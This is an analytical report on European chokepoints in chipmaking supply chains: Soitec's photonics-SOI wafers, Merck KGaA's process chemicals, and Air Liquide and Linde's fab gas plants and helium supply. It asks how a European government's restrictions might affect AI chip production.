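In China, Simgui can make 450,000 SOI wafers a year, in 150 and 200 mm sizes, using the Smart Cut process. It sells them only to Soitec, which distributes them worldwide. In March 2026, Soitec agreed to extend its licensing arrangement with Simgui's parent, National Silicon Industry Group, by ten years, with no new transfer of technology. Simgui probably could not soon replace Soitec's 300 mm photonics wafers, but it has years of experience using Smart Cut on smaller wafers, and some optical chips still use 200 mm wafers.

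Soitec's patents are a weaker barrier than their number suggests. The company had nearly 4,300 active patents in mid-2025 and, by its own count, nearly 4,800 a year later. But patents normally last 20 years from filing, so those that Shin-Etsu Handotai licensed in 1997 have expired, and anyone may now implant hydrogen in a wafer and split it. The several hundred patents that still protect Smart Cut cover its use in new products, improvements to particular production steps and ways of cutting costs. These must be worth something, because Shin-Etsu Handotai renewed its licence long after the oldest patents had lapsed. In an emergency, though, a company could make wafers first and argue about royalties later, particularly if its own government wanted the wafers.

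Time is a bigger obstacle. Soitec's Singapore plant, which already made RF-SOI and FD-SOI in volume, was qualifying for photonics-SOI in June 2025. It won its first customer approvals around the spring of 2026, so the work took at least nine months even with Soitec's own recipe. Shin-Etsu Handotai would probably need longer to move from small to large volumes, unless customers have already approved its wafers. Some may have done so quietly because they rely so heavily on one supplier.

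### How fast Soitec can add output

Until about the end of March 2026, Soitec made photonics-SOI only in France, with 200 mm wafers at its Bernin 1 plant and 300 mm wafers at Bernin 2. By July, a first group of customers had approved the Singapore plant for volume production, and Soitec was still seeking approval from the others.

Soitec has a good deal of spare factory space because its other markets have been weak. Bernin 2 can make 750,000 SOI wafers a year and Singapore nearly 800,000, but Soitec built much of that capacity for phone chips, and phone-chip makers have spent years running down surplus stock. In May 2026 the company was still warning that under-used factories would hurt its profits. Chief executive Laurent Rémont told Vifflin that Soitec was moving production between its businesses and installing more tools in existing cleanrooms, which he said would "cover easily" the current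 year and the next.

Some of the extra space is in Bernin 4, which Soitec opened in September 2023 with a planned capacity of up to 500,000 silicon carbide wafers a year for electric vehicles. Demand for electric cars grew more slowly than expected, and customers took longer over approvals. Soitec wrote down the silicon carbide equipment and related assets by €41 million in the year to March 2026. In November, it announced that it was converting Bernin 4 to SOI.

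Soitec also has an empty building in Singapore. It began this extension in December 2022, planning to double the site's eventual capacity to two million wafers a year. When demand for phone wafers fell, it wrote off €29 million of the building's value. Rémont estimated in August that equipping the building could add capacity within six to twelve months. He didn't expect to need an entirely new plant until around 2029.

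Demand seems to have outgrown that plan within weeks. In November Soitec raised its investment budget for the year from about €100 million to €130 million, and said it had strengthened its finances so that it could convert the Singapore extension as well. It expects photonics-SOI sales to more than triple in the year to March 2027. Higher prices may explain part of the increase, but output must be rising fast too.

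Six to twelve months is much quicker than the four years Siltronic took to bring its new Singapore plant to commercial readiness. Soitec already has the building and needs no crystal furnaces. It is unclear whether the estimate includes the time customers need to approve wafers from a new production line. Approval may be quick at the moment, since Rémont described customers as "more desperate to get wafers" than choosy about where Soitec makes them.

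For a government, the move to Singapore matters as much as the extra volume. In 2025, a halt at Bernin would have stopped all of Soitec's photonics-SOI production. By the end of 2026, the Singapore plant could keep supplying customers that have approved its wafers, provided it had raw wafers and could legally ship. Converting the empty building would increase Singapore's share further. Soitec doesn't publish how its photonics output is split between France and Singapore.

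### Doing without photonics-SOI

Manufacturers still make the kinds of optical link that came before silicon photonics. The closest substitute for a silicon photonics module is one in which each lane has its own indium phosphide laser, with a modulator built into the same chip. It works over the same fibre and distances, and pluggable modules follow common standards, so a data centre operator can often plug either kind into the same socket.

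These lasers are hard to make in sufficient numbers. An 800-gigabit module usually has eight lanes, so it needs eight of them. A silicon-photonics module can feed several lanes from one simpler laser, so it needs only two to four. Replacing silicon-photonics modules with ones that use these lasers would therefore increase demand for indium phosphide chips just when the material is scarce. Hsu argues that the bottleneck in optical modules is already shifting to the wafers used to make lasers. Bonnin describes indium phosphide wafers as expensive, fragile and limited in size. They are typically 100 mm across or less, and a 100 mm wafer has a ninth of the area of a 300 mm one.

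Soitec is trying to ease this shortage with the same layer-transfer method. It has developed a wafer with half a micrometre of indium phosphide on a silicon base, to replace solid indium phosphide wafers 500 micrometres thick. If the product succeeds, the main alternative to photonics-SOI could also depend partly on Soitec.

For short distances, data centres can use small gallium arsenide lasers that emit light straight up from the chip. They are cheap and use little power, but they send light through a wider type of fibre, where it takes paths of different lengths and the pulses blur. At 100 gigabits per second per lane they reach roughly 50 to 100 metres, enough to link nearby rows of cabinets but not the far ends of a large hall.

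Copper cables need no laser, and Nvidia already uses them to connect the 72 GPUs in its NVL72 cabinets to each other. But the signal in copper fades faster as the data rate rises, so an unpowered cable can carry 100 gigabits per second per lane for two or three metres, and 200 gigabits for little more than one. Cables with amplifying chips in the plugs reach a few metres further. Vifflin reports that copper is becoming less attractive in AI data centres because of its limits on power and performance.

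In a shortage, operators would probably combine these options. They could use copper and short-reach lasers for every link within their range and save the remaining silicon-photonics and indium phosphide modules for longer links. They might also accept slower connections, which would leave some accelerators waiting for data.

Co-packaged optics would make it harder for customers to switch materials. An operator can replace a pluggable module in minutes, but the optical chip in a co-packaged switch is built in, so changing its material would mean redesigning the package. As long as most optical links use pluggable modules, customers have alternatives, even if those are in short supply.

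## Chemicals for depositing, patterning, etching and polishing: Merck KGaA and others

Merck KGaA, a German group separate from the American drug company Merck & Co., sells chemicals for most of the steps in chipmaking. Its *Semiconductor Materials* lists products including photoresists, precursors, polishing products and more than 40 specialty gases. Merck KGaA has competitors in all of these product families, so if it is hard to replace, the reason must be particular products used at particular steps.

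Making the trenches that separate neighbouring transistors takes nearly every type of chemical that Merck sells. The figures below are typical of DRAM, the memory chips that manufacturers stack to make HBM. Logic chips need similar trenches.

### Printing and etching a trench

Once the fab has printed the pattern in the photoresist, a liquid developer dissolves part of the resist and leaves lines perhaps 15 nanometres apart. The fab rinses the developer away with water, which can wreck the pattern as it dries, because surface tension pulls neighbouring lines together with a pressure of

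Δ*p* = 2*γ* cos *θ* / *d*

*γ* is the surface tension of the liquid, *θ* the angle at which it meets the resist and *d* the gap between the lines. For water at an angle of 60 degrees and a gap of 15 nanometres, the pressure is nearly 50 atmospheres, enough to topple narrow lines. Suppliers therefore sell rinses with additives that lower the surface tension.

Merck sells such rinses, as well as photoresists and hardmasks, which are tougher layers that protect the wafer during etching. However, the Japanese companies JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm dominate photoresists for the finest patterns. Merck is also working on directed self-assembly, which uses polymers that separate into regular stripes by themselves. In The Korea Times' *Merck highlights materials solutions for new chip architectures at SEMICON Korea*, the company presents the technique as a way to deal with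 random errors in the printed pattern.

Next, the fab etches the trench with a plasma, a gas that an electric field has broken into reactive fragments and ions. The ions strike the bottom of the trench, while a thin deposit from the gas protects the walls. If the deposit is too thick, the trench closes up, and if it is too thin, the walls bulge.

Chipmakers usually etch silicon with chlorine and bromine compounds, and glass with carbon-fluorine gases. Air Liquide, Merck and the Japanese companies Resonac and Daikin all sell etching gases. Air Liquide says its enScribe gases warm the climate less than the older ones they replace and cut customers' emissions by over 100,000 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent a year. Chipmakers had to retune their etching recipes to adopt these gases, which suggests they will requalify a step when they have a good enough reason.

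### Lining and filling it

Etching leaves a trench about 15 nanometres wide and 300 deep, the proportions of a lift shaft in a 20-storey building. The fab first lines the trench with about three nanometres of glass. If both ingredients of the glass entered the chamber together, they would react fastest near the top of the trench and might seal it before the glass covered the bottom.

Atomic layer deposition avoids this by adding the ingredients one at a time. A precursor, in this case a silicon compound, flows in, and its molecules attach to the surface until there is no room for more. Pumps remove the excess. An oxygen plasma then strips off the unwanted parts of the molecules and turns the silicon into glass. Each round adds about a tenth of a nanometre, so the lining takes around 30 rounds.

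The precursor has to evaporate easily, survive heating, and react with the surface but not with itself. If it breaks up too early, the film comes out uneven, and if it breaks up incompletely, carbon stays in the glass. Most molecules fail these requirements, but many companies sell the ones that work. CCPC's *Determination of Merger Notification M/19/011* (2019), the Irish competition regulator's decision on Merck's purchase of a rival, lists twelve other significant competitors in precursors, including Air Liquide, Japan's Adeka, the American company Entegris and several South Korean firms.

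The lining leaves a gap of nine nanometres, which Merck's customers can fill with a spin-on insulator. This is a liquid polymer of silicon, nitrogen and hydrogen that spreads over the spinning wafer and runs into the trenches. Heating it in steam turns it into glass:

SiH₂NH + 2 H₂O → SiO₂ + NH₃ + 2 H₂

The material shrinks as it hardens and can crack or pull away from the trench walls. The steam also has to reach the bottom of the trench without attacking the silicon behind the lining. So the fab has to tune the polymer, lining and heating together, and a different polymer may not work with the existing lining and furnace settings.

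Samsung SDI sells similar liquids to memory makers. Chipmakers can also fill trenches by condensing a vapour into a liquid on the wafer, or by continuing atomic layer deposition until the gap closes. Switching methods requires different machines, though, and a busy fab may not have any free.

### Cleaning the chamber and polishing the wafer

The walls of a deposition chamber collect the same film as the wafers. Once the film is thick enough it flakes, and the flakes ruin chips. Fabs remove it with nitrogen trifluoride, which a plasma breaks down to release fluorine atoms. The overall reaction with glass is

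3 SiO₂ + 4 NF₃ → 3 SiF₄ + 2 N₂ + 3 O₂

Nitrogen trifluoride turns glass into gases that pumps can remove, and each gram of glass takes at least 1.6 grams of it. The market report *Global Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Market Analysis and Forecast 2026-2032* lists SK and Hyosung in South Korea, Kanto Denka and Mitsui Chemical in Japan and PERIC in China among the main producers, alongside Merck. Because they all sell the same molecule and it never becomes part of a chip, Merck's nitrogen trifluoride is probably one of its easiest products to replace, as long as the other producers have enough to sell.

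Filling the trenches also covers the rest of the wafer with glass. To remove it, a machine presses the wafer against a turning pad soaked in slurry, a liquid that contains abrasive particles and reactive chemicals. It has to stop when it reaches a thin layer of silicon nitride that marks the correct height. The speed of removal roughly follows Preston's equation:

removal rate = *k* × pressure × speed

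The constant *k* depends on the slurry, the pad and the material being polished. Some parts of the wafer clear sooner than others. If 30 nanometres of glass remain elsewhere when the first areas clear, the machine has to keep polishing, which wears down the exposed nitride. With a slurry that removes glass 50 times as fast as nitride, those areas lose 0.6 nanometres of nitride. If the slurry removes glass only five times as fast, they lose six nanometres, and the trenches end up at noticeably different heights.

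If a replacement slurry has the wrong ratio of removal rates, the chipmaker cannot correct it with the machine's settings, because pressure and speed change both rates by the same proportion. The slurry's maker has to change the recipe.

Merck calls itself the global leader in polishing technology. Its rivals include Entegris, Fujifilm, Resonac and Qnity, the former electronics business of the American chemicals group DuPont.

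### How Merck put its range together

Merck owes much of this range to its purchase of Versum Materials, an American company. Versum had been part of the gas company Air Products and was one of the world's largest suppliers of advanced slurries and precursors, according to Versum Materials' *Spin-off from Air Products complete; company poised to build on leadership position*. The price was $53 a share in cash (Merck KGaA, 2019), and Merck completed the purchase in October 2019, according to filings listed by CapEdge, a database of company reports.

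Before it bought Versum, Merck KGaA sold photoresists, spin-on insulators, precursors and the abrasive particles for slurries. Versum added finished slurries, cleaning liquids, specialty gases, more precursors and the cabinets that feed chemicals into a fab's machines. Merck planned to keep Versum's Arizona headquarters as its main American base for electronic materials. Part of what Merck now sells to chipmakers therefore comes from an American business, which could complicate any German attempt to control those sales.

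| Product family | How Merck came to sell it | Some other sellers | Likely difficulty of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursors | Its own business, enlarged by Versum | Air Liquide, Adeka, Entegris, DNF | Moderate for a common molecule, higher for a tailored one |
| Spin-on insulators | Sold before Versum | Samsung SDI | High, because the lining and heating steps depend on the polymer |
| Photoresists and related chemicals | Sold before Versum | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical, Fujifilm | High for any single resist or rinse, though Merck is not the leader in the finest patterns |
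| Slurries and cleaning liquids | Mostly from Versum | Entegris, Fujifilm, Resonac, Qnity | High, because each recipe suits particular films |
| Specialty gases | From Versum | SK, Hyosung, Kanto Denka, PERIC | Low if rivals have spare output |

Chipmakers don't publish which of these rivals they have approved for which step, so the last column is a judgement based on how the products work.

### Molybdenum

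European suppliers have an unusually strong position in molybdenum, a metal that is starting to replace tungsten in the finest wiring. The two metals conduct about equally well in bulk. In very narrow lines, electrons often hit the walls, which raises tungsten's resistance more because its electrons normally travel further between collisions. *钨退钼进，势不可挡？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, says that molybdenum's resistance rises only about 60 per cent as much as tungsten's at this scale.

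Molybdenum also makes better use of the space. Fabs usually deposit tungsten from tungsten hexafluoride, and they protect the surrounding material with a barrier film that conducts badly. In a hole 20 nanometres wide, a three-nanometre barrier on each wall leaves less than half of the cross-section for tungsten. Molybdenum can do without the barrier. Its usual precursor, molybdenum dioxide dichloride, contains no fluorine and reacts with hydrogen to leave the metal:

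MoO₂Cl₂ + 3 H₂ → Mo + 2 H₂O + 2 HCl

The precursor is a corrosive solid, but the machines need a steady flow of gas. Heating turns it directly into vapour, but evaporation cools the remaining solid and slows the flow. Rivers, who runs Entegris's precursor business, says it is difficult to keep the material pure from the factory to the machine. Air Liquide says chipmakers had used solid metal chlorides for two decades, but only for extremely thin layers, because they could not get enough vapour. Its Subleem system heats the solid in specially designed canisters inside the fab.

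According to Air Liquide's *Molybdenum* (2026), the company was the first to offer a complete solution and has opened the world's largest plant for molybdenum precursors, in South Korea. Merck followed with a South Korean plant in October 2026. Benjamin Hein, who runs Merck's electronics business, says customers expect one supplier to provide the precursor, its packaging and the delivery system (Nam, *Merck opens new semiconductor materials facility in Korea*, 2026). Buying everything together is convenient, but it ties the fab more closely to the supplier. If deliveries stopped, a new supplier would need canisters that fit the fab's existing delivery cabinets.

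Other companies can make the molecule, which limits what Europe could do with this position. Entegris sells molybdenum precursors, and Japan's Furuchi (*High Purity Chloride*) and America's Materion (*Semiconductor Materials*) advertise molybdenum dioxide dichloride. Interelectronix's *Samsung's Adoption of Molybdenum in Gen 9 V-NAND*, an article on an electronics supplier's website, reports that Samsung was buying from both Entegris and Air Liquide and testing samples from Merck. If that is right, Samsung arranged a second source almost as soon as it adopted the material.

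The other limit is that chipmakers appear to be adopting molybdenum mainly in NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and solid-state drives. The head of Merck's thin films business says this in Nam's report, adding that DRAM and logic could follow. The Korea Herald's *Executive highlights molybdenum push and Korea investment for 2nm era* quotes another Merck manager who expects customers to gain experience with NAND first. Wallstreetcn's article suggests that molybdenum is already in nearly all of the newest HBM, but its HBM figures seem to concern solid blocks of the metal rather than precursors. Merck's more cautious account is more convincing because the company would gain from saying that DRAM makers had already switched.

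AI servers need NAND for storage, but accelerators can run without the newest kind. TechSpot's *SK Hynix moves 375-layer NAND into mass production, replacing tungsten with molybdenum* (2026) reports that SK Hynix will make its new chips in the same fabs as its 321-layer generation. If molybdenum ran short, the company could probably keep making the older chips for a while, provided it could get enough tungsten hexafluoride.

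A year's stock would also be easy to hold. Wallstreetcn estimates that Samsung will need about 10 tonnes of molybdenum material in 2026 and 80 tonnes in 2030. Interelectronix put the material's price at roughly ten times that of tungsten hexafluoride. Even with tungsten hexafluoride at its inflated April 2026 price of about $150 a kilogram, ten tonnes of the molybdenum material would cost around $15 million.

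### Why a chemical with many sellers can be hard to replace

Slurries, photoresists and cleaning liquids are mixtures whose recipes suppliers keep secret. According to the Irish decision, Versum developed most of its precursors, slurries and cleaning liquids with customers and tailored them to those customers' needs. A rival's slurry for the same step may therefore not suit a given fab, because the rival developed it for another company's films.

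Replacing one chemical can also force the fab to replace others. Entegris' *Migrating to Molybdenum* describes how a change of metal affects etching, polishing and filtering, and why the cleaning liquid used after polishing has to match the residue. Entegris sells products for all these steps, so it has a reason to stress the connections, but the chemistry supports them. A new polishing slurry leaves different residue, so the fab may have to requalify the cleaner as well.

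Getting a different mixture approved probably takes longer than the 26 weeks of one full test round, but less than the three to four years that chip companies estimated for replacing PFAS with an available substitute. Stocks may not last that long. Polysilicon keeps for years, but many photoresists and slurries expire after six to twelve months, so a fab would have to throw away whatever it couldn't use in that time. If a German export ban cut off a fab's only approved slurry and a replacement took 18 months to approve, even a full store would run out well before the replacement was ready.

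This argument holds only if the fab has no second approved supplier. The best public evidence on this comes from a customer of both Merck and Versum, which told the Irish regulator that the merger would cut its precursor suppliers from five to four. The regulator didn't identify the customer, but it named five sellers of precursors in Ireland: Merck, Versum, Fujifilm, Air Liquide and the American gas company Praxair. The customer may well have been buying from all five.

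A fab with four precursor suppliers may have only one for each precursor, for example if it buys a silicon compound from one company and a metal compound from another. Still, the customer said it would look beyond its existing suppliers after the merger, which suggests it knew of others it could approve. The regulator cleared the deal, noting that the buyers were companies such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC, with much larger revenues than Merck or Versum.

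A ban would affect the fab sooner if governments acted together. Two of the four suppliers left after the merger were European. If all four had equal shares and interchangeable products, a German ban would remove a quarter of the fab's supply, and three months of stock would cover the shortfall for a year. A joint French and German ban would remove half, and the stock would last six months. The published decision leaves out the real shares.

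Even approved rival suppliers may have little material to spare. In July 2026, Qnity warned that AI chips had stretched order windows for electronic materials to six months (Wang, 2026, *AI chip complexity stretches electronic materials order windows to six months*).

Tungsten hexafluoride is a simple molecule with sellers in several countries, but a shortage of it can still last a long time if producers have to add capacity. 赵 (2026) reported in *日本两厂7月停产在即，芯片制造关键气体六氟化钨价格暴涨200%* that two Japanese producers with about a quarter of world capacity were due to stop making it permanently in July 2026, and that building and qualifying new capacity usually takes 18 to 24 months. Industry stocks were already low, according to Liang (2026) in *AI chip race sends WF6 prices soaring after Japan supply shock*. By September, China's PERIC was expanding its output, although Chinese export controls had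 pushed up the price of tungsten, according to Liu (2026) in *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands*. Much of the 18 to 24 months is spent building plants, so a rival with an idle production line could move faster.

Patents protect Merck less than secrecy does. Like Soitec's, Merck's patents expire, and in an emergency a rival could use the patented inventions first and pay later. Some important materials can be patented only in part. Chemists have known molybdenum dioxide dichloride for well over a century, for example, so companies can patent ways of purifying, packaging or using it but not the compound itself. A secret slurry recipe does not expire, and no government outside Germany could order Merck's headquarters to reveal it. Rivals would have to develop their own version with help from the chipmaker, which has years of measurements of how the original behaves.

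Chipmakers also reconsider their suppliers with each new generation of chips, as they did when they moved from tungsten to molybdenum. A product that is irreplaceable in today's process may not be needed in the next, two or three years later. A public threat to withhold it would make customers look harder for an alternative then, and perhaps sooner.

### Is there a chemical that only Merck can supply?

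Neither Merck nor its large customers disclose which products have a single approved maker. Merck claims leadership in polishing, but its product list includes no claim of a monopoly in any product family. The Irish decision compares worldwide precursor sales, but the published version omits the market shares.

A fab could still depend on a single supplier for some product. Chipmaking takes more than a thousand steps and uses so many tailored mixtures that it would be surprising if every leading fab had a second approved supplier for each one. The most likely sole-source products are slurries, cleaning liquids and rinses that Merck developed with one customer. Tailored precursors for new logic and memory chips are also possible, since Merck KGaA (2025) reported record sales of thin-film materials as AI demand surged.

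A shortage of such a product might stop a production line even if the product brings in very little money, because a fab can't sell wafers that have missed a polishing step. But the shortage would probably affect only one chipmaker's process. A German government that wanted to slow AI chip production would have to learn from Merck which product to restrict, while the chipmaker already knows and can prepare. The government would also have to control the plant that makes it, which may well be in Asia or the United States.

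### Other European chemical makers

The Irish decision lists BASF, the German chemicals group, among Merck's competitors in precursors. BASF is therefore a possible substitute for Merck, but a German ban on precursors would presumably cover both companies.

The Belgian company Syensqo supplies materials for chipmaking machines rather than for wafers. DIGITIMES's *Syensqo showcased advanced materials enabling AI-era semiconductor manufacturing at SEMICON Taiwan 2026* (2026), a company announcement, presents new grades of Tecnoflon, a rubber in which fluorine replaces nearly all the hydrogen. Manufacturers mould it into seals that keep air out of etching and deposition chambers, where ordinary rubber would break down in the plasma and shed particles onto the wafers. Fabs replace these seals regularly, so a lasting shortage would eventually stop machines. However, Japan's Daikin sells competing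 materials, and the seals are small and easy to store.

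## How Air Liquide and Linde supply gases to fabs

Air Liquide is a French company, and Linde, which has its head office in England, grew out of a merger between a German and an American company. Fabs use nitrogen too fast to store more than a few days' supply, so both companies build plants beside their customers' fabs and pipe the gas in. These plants make nitrogen, oxygen and argon from air. Helium, neon, krypton and xenon are too scarce in air for a fab's own plant to supply, so they arrive by ship and truck.

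### Separating air

Air is about 78 per cent nitrogen, 21 per cent oxygen and 1 per cent argon. Nitrogen boils at −196°C, argon at −186°C and oxygen at −183°C, and an air separation plant uses these differences to separate the gases.

Compressors squeeze the air, and beds of adsorbent pellets remove water vapour and carbon dioxide, which would otherwise freeze and block the pipes. A heat exchanger then uses cold gas leaving the plant to chill the air. Letting some of the compressed gas expand cools it further, until part of the air turns liquid at the foot of an insulated distillation column.

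Vapour rises through the column and meets liquid trickling down. Each time they meet, some oxygen condenses and some nitrogen boils off, because nitrogen evaporates more easily. After dozens of these exchanges, the vapour at the top is almost pure nitrogen and the liquid at the bottom is rich in oxygen. Argon boils only three degrees below oxygen, so extracting it takes another column with many more stages. *Invisible materials*, an article about Linde's gas business by Pilgrim and Stockman, who both work there, says extracting argon often isn't worthwhile in smaller plants.

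By their figures, the distilled gases contain fewer than ten impurity molecules per billion. Carbon monoxide is one of these impurities. It boils within five degrees of nitrogen, so it tends to rise up the distillation column with it. Catalysts can turn it into carbon dioxide, which adsorbent beds trap, and reactive metals bind leftover oxygen. Air Liquide's *TCN™ Nitrogen Generator* specifies less than one part per billion of impurities after this treatment, and Linde's purifiers reach parts per trillion. MKS's *Semiconductor Gas Storage and Delivery*, a guide from an equipment maker, gives the usual purity of delivered nitrogen as 99.999 per cent, which allows ten thousand times as much contamination as Air Liquide's limit. That figure probably describes less advanced fabs, or gas that still has to pass through a purifier near the tool.

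One part per billion of an impurity matters because gas molecules hit a surface so often. In nitrogen at atmospheric pressure with that much oxygen, about 3 × 10¹⁴ oxygen molecules strike each square centimetre of a wafer every second. Silicon has about 7 × 10¹⁴ surface atoms in the same area, so there is one hit for every surface atom within three seconds. Most of the molecules bounce off a cool wafer, but many would react with hot, bare silicon.

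### Linde's plant beside TSMC in Phoenix

Linde supplies nitrogen, oxygen and argon to TSMC's complex in Phoenix, Arizona, which makes Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors among other chips. Linde (2021) put the initial investment at about $600 million. Based on city filings, Phoenix Business Journal's *$600 million gas plant planned to support Phoenix semiconductor manufacturing facility* describes two separation plants, with columns up to 165 feet high, and about 8,000 feet of pipeline in a trench. Linde owns the purifiers at the end of the line, but they stand on the second floor of TSMC's utility building.

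The site has since grown to three separation units, and Linde plans to spend $1 billion on two more to supply two new fabs (Linde, 2026).

Inside a fab, pipes carry nitrogen to every tool, where it pushes out air, moisture and leftover chemicals. Vacuum pumps need a constant flow of it even when the tools are idle. The units that destroy waste gases need it too, because some of those gases catch fire on contact with air. Fabs use oxygen to grow layers of glass, and argon to sustain the plasmas for etching and deposition. Hydrogen cleans oxide off the silicon before epitaxy and removes tin from the light sources of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns.

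A plant that Air Liquide is building in Boise, Idaho, gives an idea of how much nitrogen a large fab uses. Air Liquide (2024) named the memory maker Micron as the plant's main customer. The plant can make 62,100 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour, measured at 0°C and atmospheric pressure, or about 1,860 tonnes a day. At Air Liquide's stated nitrogen recovery rate of 97 per cent, it needs about 82,000 cubic metres of air an hour. Some of the output will go to other customers in the region, so Micron's fab may use less than the plant can make. Festo, which sells valves for controlling nitrogen, says large fabs use up to 50,000 cubic metres an hour.

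It would be hard to bring in that much nitrogen by road. A tanker carries roughly 20 tonnes of liquid nitrogen, so the Boise plant's output would fill 93 tankers a day. Making liquid nitrogen also takes about three times as much electricity as making the gas. Almost all 300 mm fabs therefore get their nitrogen from a plant on the site or, in some science parks, through a pipeline from a larger plant that serves several fabs.

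### When the gas stops

Gas companies keep liquid nitrogen in tanks beside the nitrogen plant. If the plant stops, pumps send the liquid through vaporizers, where the warmth of the outside air turns it back into gas. Air Liquide needs this back-up even without a serious failure. Its *Electronics Carrier Gas Yard* puts the average availability of the company's nitrogen plants at over 99 per cent, which still allows up to 88 hours without production each year.

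Pilgrim and Stockman say the tanks usually hold several days' worth. Three days' supply at the Boise plant's full rate would be about 5,600 tonnes, or 280 tankers. Deliveries could make that last a little longer. *Air Products Brings On-Stream World's Largest Ultra High Purity Nitrogen Plant*, an old announcement from an American competitor, describes a plant in Taiwan that makes 400 tonnes of liquid nitrogen and oxygen a day. Even if all of that were nitrogen and went to one fab of this size, it would cover about a fifth of the fab's needs and make three days' stock last less than four days.

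These figures assume that the back-up works, but it may have failed in Phoenix in September 2025. Culpium's *TSMC Arizona Outage Saw Fab Halt, Apple Wafers Scrapped* reported, from unnamed sources, that a power fault at Linde's plant cut off the gas, stopped TSMC's fab for at least a few hours and led TSMC to scrap thousands of wafers. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms September power outage at Fab 21 in Arizona*, TSMC confirmed a power cut at a supplier but not the losses. Neither account explains why the stored liquid didn't replace the lost supply. The pumps that feed the vaporizers need electricity, so the same fault may have stopped them.

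A brief interruption to the nitrogen supply can ruin wafers, because nitrogen keeps air and moisture out of the tools. Ronnie Chalmers, who runs Air Liquide's business in Asia, said that losing nitrogen for even a few minutes could be "catastrophic" (Faulkner, 2025, *Air Liquide on Industrial Gas Solutions*). He had a commercial interest in stressing reliability, but a faulty nitrogen system had already contaminated wafers and equipment at a Micron fab in Taiwan (McGrath, 2017, *Micron Fab Incident Disrupts DRAM Supply*). The research firm DRAMeXchange put the loss at about 60,000 wafer starts a month.

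### Who could keep the plant running

If a fab's only nitrogen plant shut down for good, the fab would stop within days, long before anyone could build another. Bulk gas therefore seems to be the best chokepoint among the products that European companies sell to chipmakers, although a European government would have to tell the owner to stop running a plant in another country.

If Linde ordered its Phoenix employees to shut off TSMC's gas, the equipment would remain in place, and TSMC and the US government would have strong reasons to keep the employees working under someone else's direction. The operation uses Arizona's air and electricity, and according to city filings it has 14 plant employees and 14 truck drivers. The developer named in the filings is Linde Inc., the American company formerly called Praxair.

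Other companies also know how to run such plants. According to Culpium, TSMC runs much of its own gas supply in Taiwan. It must also rely on outside suppliers, because Linde's joint venture in Taiwan is about to spend some $800 million on gas plants that it will own and operate for the customer Linde supplies in Phoenix. Still, TSMC does seem to have engineers with relevant experience. Air Liquide and Linde also build plants for customers who operate them themselves, and when the two companies left Russia after 2022, their plants stayed there.

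A hostile parent company could still make it hard for a replacement crew to run a plant. Air Liquide's specialists monitor its plants around the clock from an operations centre for early signs of failure, and the crew would lose that help. The parent could also withhold spare parts or lock the control software. A crew that didn't know the plant might let impurities through, which could do more damage than a clean shutdown. A fab might lose days or weeks of output, but the problems would ease as the crew learned.

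Few of Air Liquide's standard nitrogen plants are within reach of a European government. A company brochure printed in December 2024 lists 102 delivered since 2011, with 96 in Asia, four in the United States, two in the Middle East and none in Europe.

### How long a new plant takes

Chipmakers choose a gas company before they build a fab. Several companies bid, and the winner designs its plant alongside the fab. Air Products and Japan's Nippon Sanso can both bid against the Europeans, and Air Products has the clearer record with leading chipmakers. Its Taiwanese plant could make 50,000 cubic metres of nitrogen gas an hour, about the most that Festo says a large fab uses. The plant fed a pipeline network whose customers included the chipmakers TSMC and UMC. Nippon Gases' *Semiconductor Specialty Gases* says that its parent, Nippon Sanso, also runs nitrogen plants beside customers' fabs and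 supplies them by pipeline, but gives no volumes or customer names. South Korea has had one fewer independent bidder since Air Liquide bought DIG Airgas, the country's leading industrial gas company, in 2026.

Once a fab is running, these rivals are much less useful to it. They can deliver liquefied gas by truck, and some could connect a pipeline if they already have a plant nearby, but otherwise they have to build a new plant.

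Two gas suppliers at one site cannot back each other up if one supplies nitrogen and the other hydrogen. This may be the case at TSMC's Phoenix site. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC AZ* (2024), a US government study, mentions two unnamed companies building bulk gas plants there. One may be Air Liquide. Air Liquide (2026) announced a plant, mainly for hydrogen, at the Arizona site of an unnamed maker of advanced chips where it was already present. That customer could also be Intel.

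The table gives the time from announcement to planned start for four recent projects. Two will serve plants where SK Hynix packages HBM, one in South Korea (Air Liquide, 2026) and one in Indiana (Air Liquide, 2026). Linde was adding its eighth separation unit at Samsung's Pyeongtaek complex.

| Site | Gas company | Announced | Planned start | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Linde | April 2025 | Mid-2026 | About 14 months |
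| SK Hynix, Cheongju, South Korea | Air Liquide | June 2026 | Late 2027 | About 18 months |
| Micron, Boise, Idaho | Air Liquide | June 2024 | Late 2025, later "by 2027" | 18 months, then up to 30 or so |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | Air Liquide | July 2026 | End of 2028 | About 30 months |

Samsung's unit has the shortest schedule, probably because Linde already had land, pipes and power at the site. Gas companies also time their plants to match the fab, so the longer schedules may reflect the chipmaker's plans more than the gas company's speed. Air Liquide now sells standard plants in prefabricated modules to save time. A replacement plant would still take at least a year, while the liquid in the tanks would last a few days.

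This gives France a little more influence over fabs that aren't built yet. If Air Liquide pulled out of the Indiana project halfway through, SK Hynix would need a new gas company, and the packaging plant might open a year or more late. The plant could start on nitrogen delivered by truck, as new fabs normally do while the gas plant is unfinished, but full production would have to wait. France could also use this influence only once, because no chipmaker would then choose Air Liquide for its next site.

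### Helium

Natural gas fields are the only practical source of helium, because air contains just five parts per million. Helium forms underground as heavy elements decay, and only a few gas deposits contain enough to be worth extracting. Producers cool it to −269°C and ship it in vacuum-insulated containers, which often take several months to reach the user, according to Pilgrim and Stockman. The liquid slowly warms and boils on the way, which makes it hard to stockpile.

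A fab uses helium at hundreds of points, many of them for cooling. During etching, plasma heats the wafer, which lies on a cold plate. The tool is kept at a near-vacuum, so little heat can cross the narrow gap between wafer and plate unless the tool lets in helium to carry it. Helium conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen and doesn't react with anything on the wafer. Hydrogen conducts slightly better, but it burns and can attack the materials on the wafer, so helium has no good substitute here. Engineers also use helium to find leaks, because its tiny atoms slip through the smallest holes, but a mixture of nitrogen and a little hydrogen can often replace it for that job.

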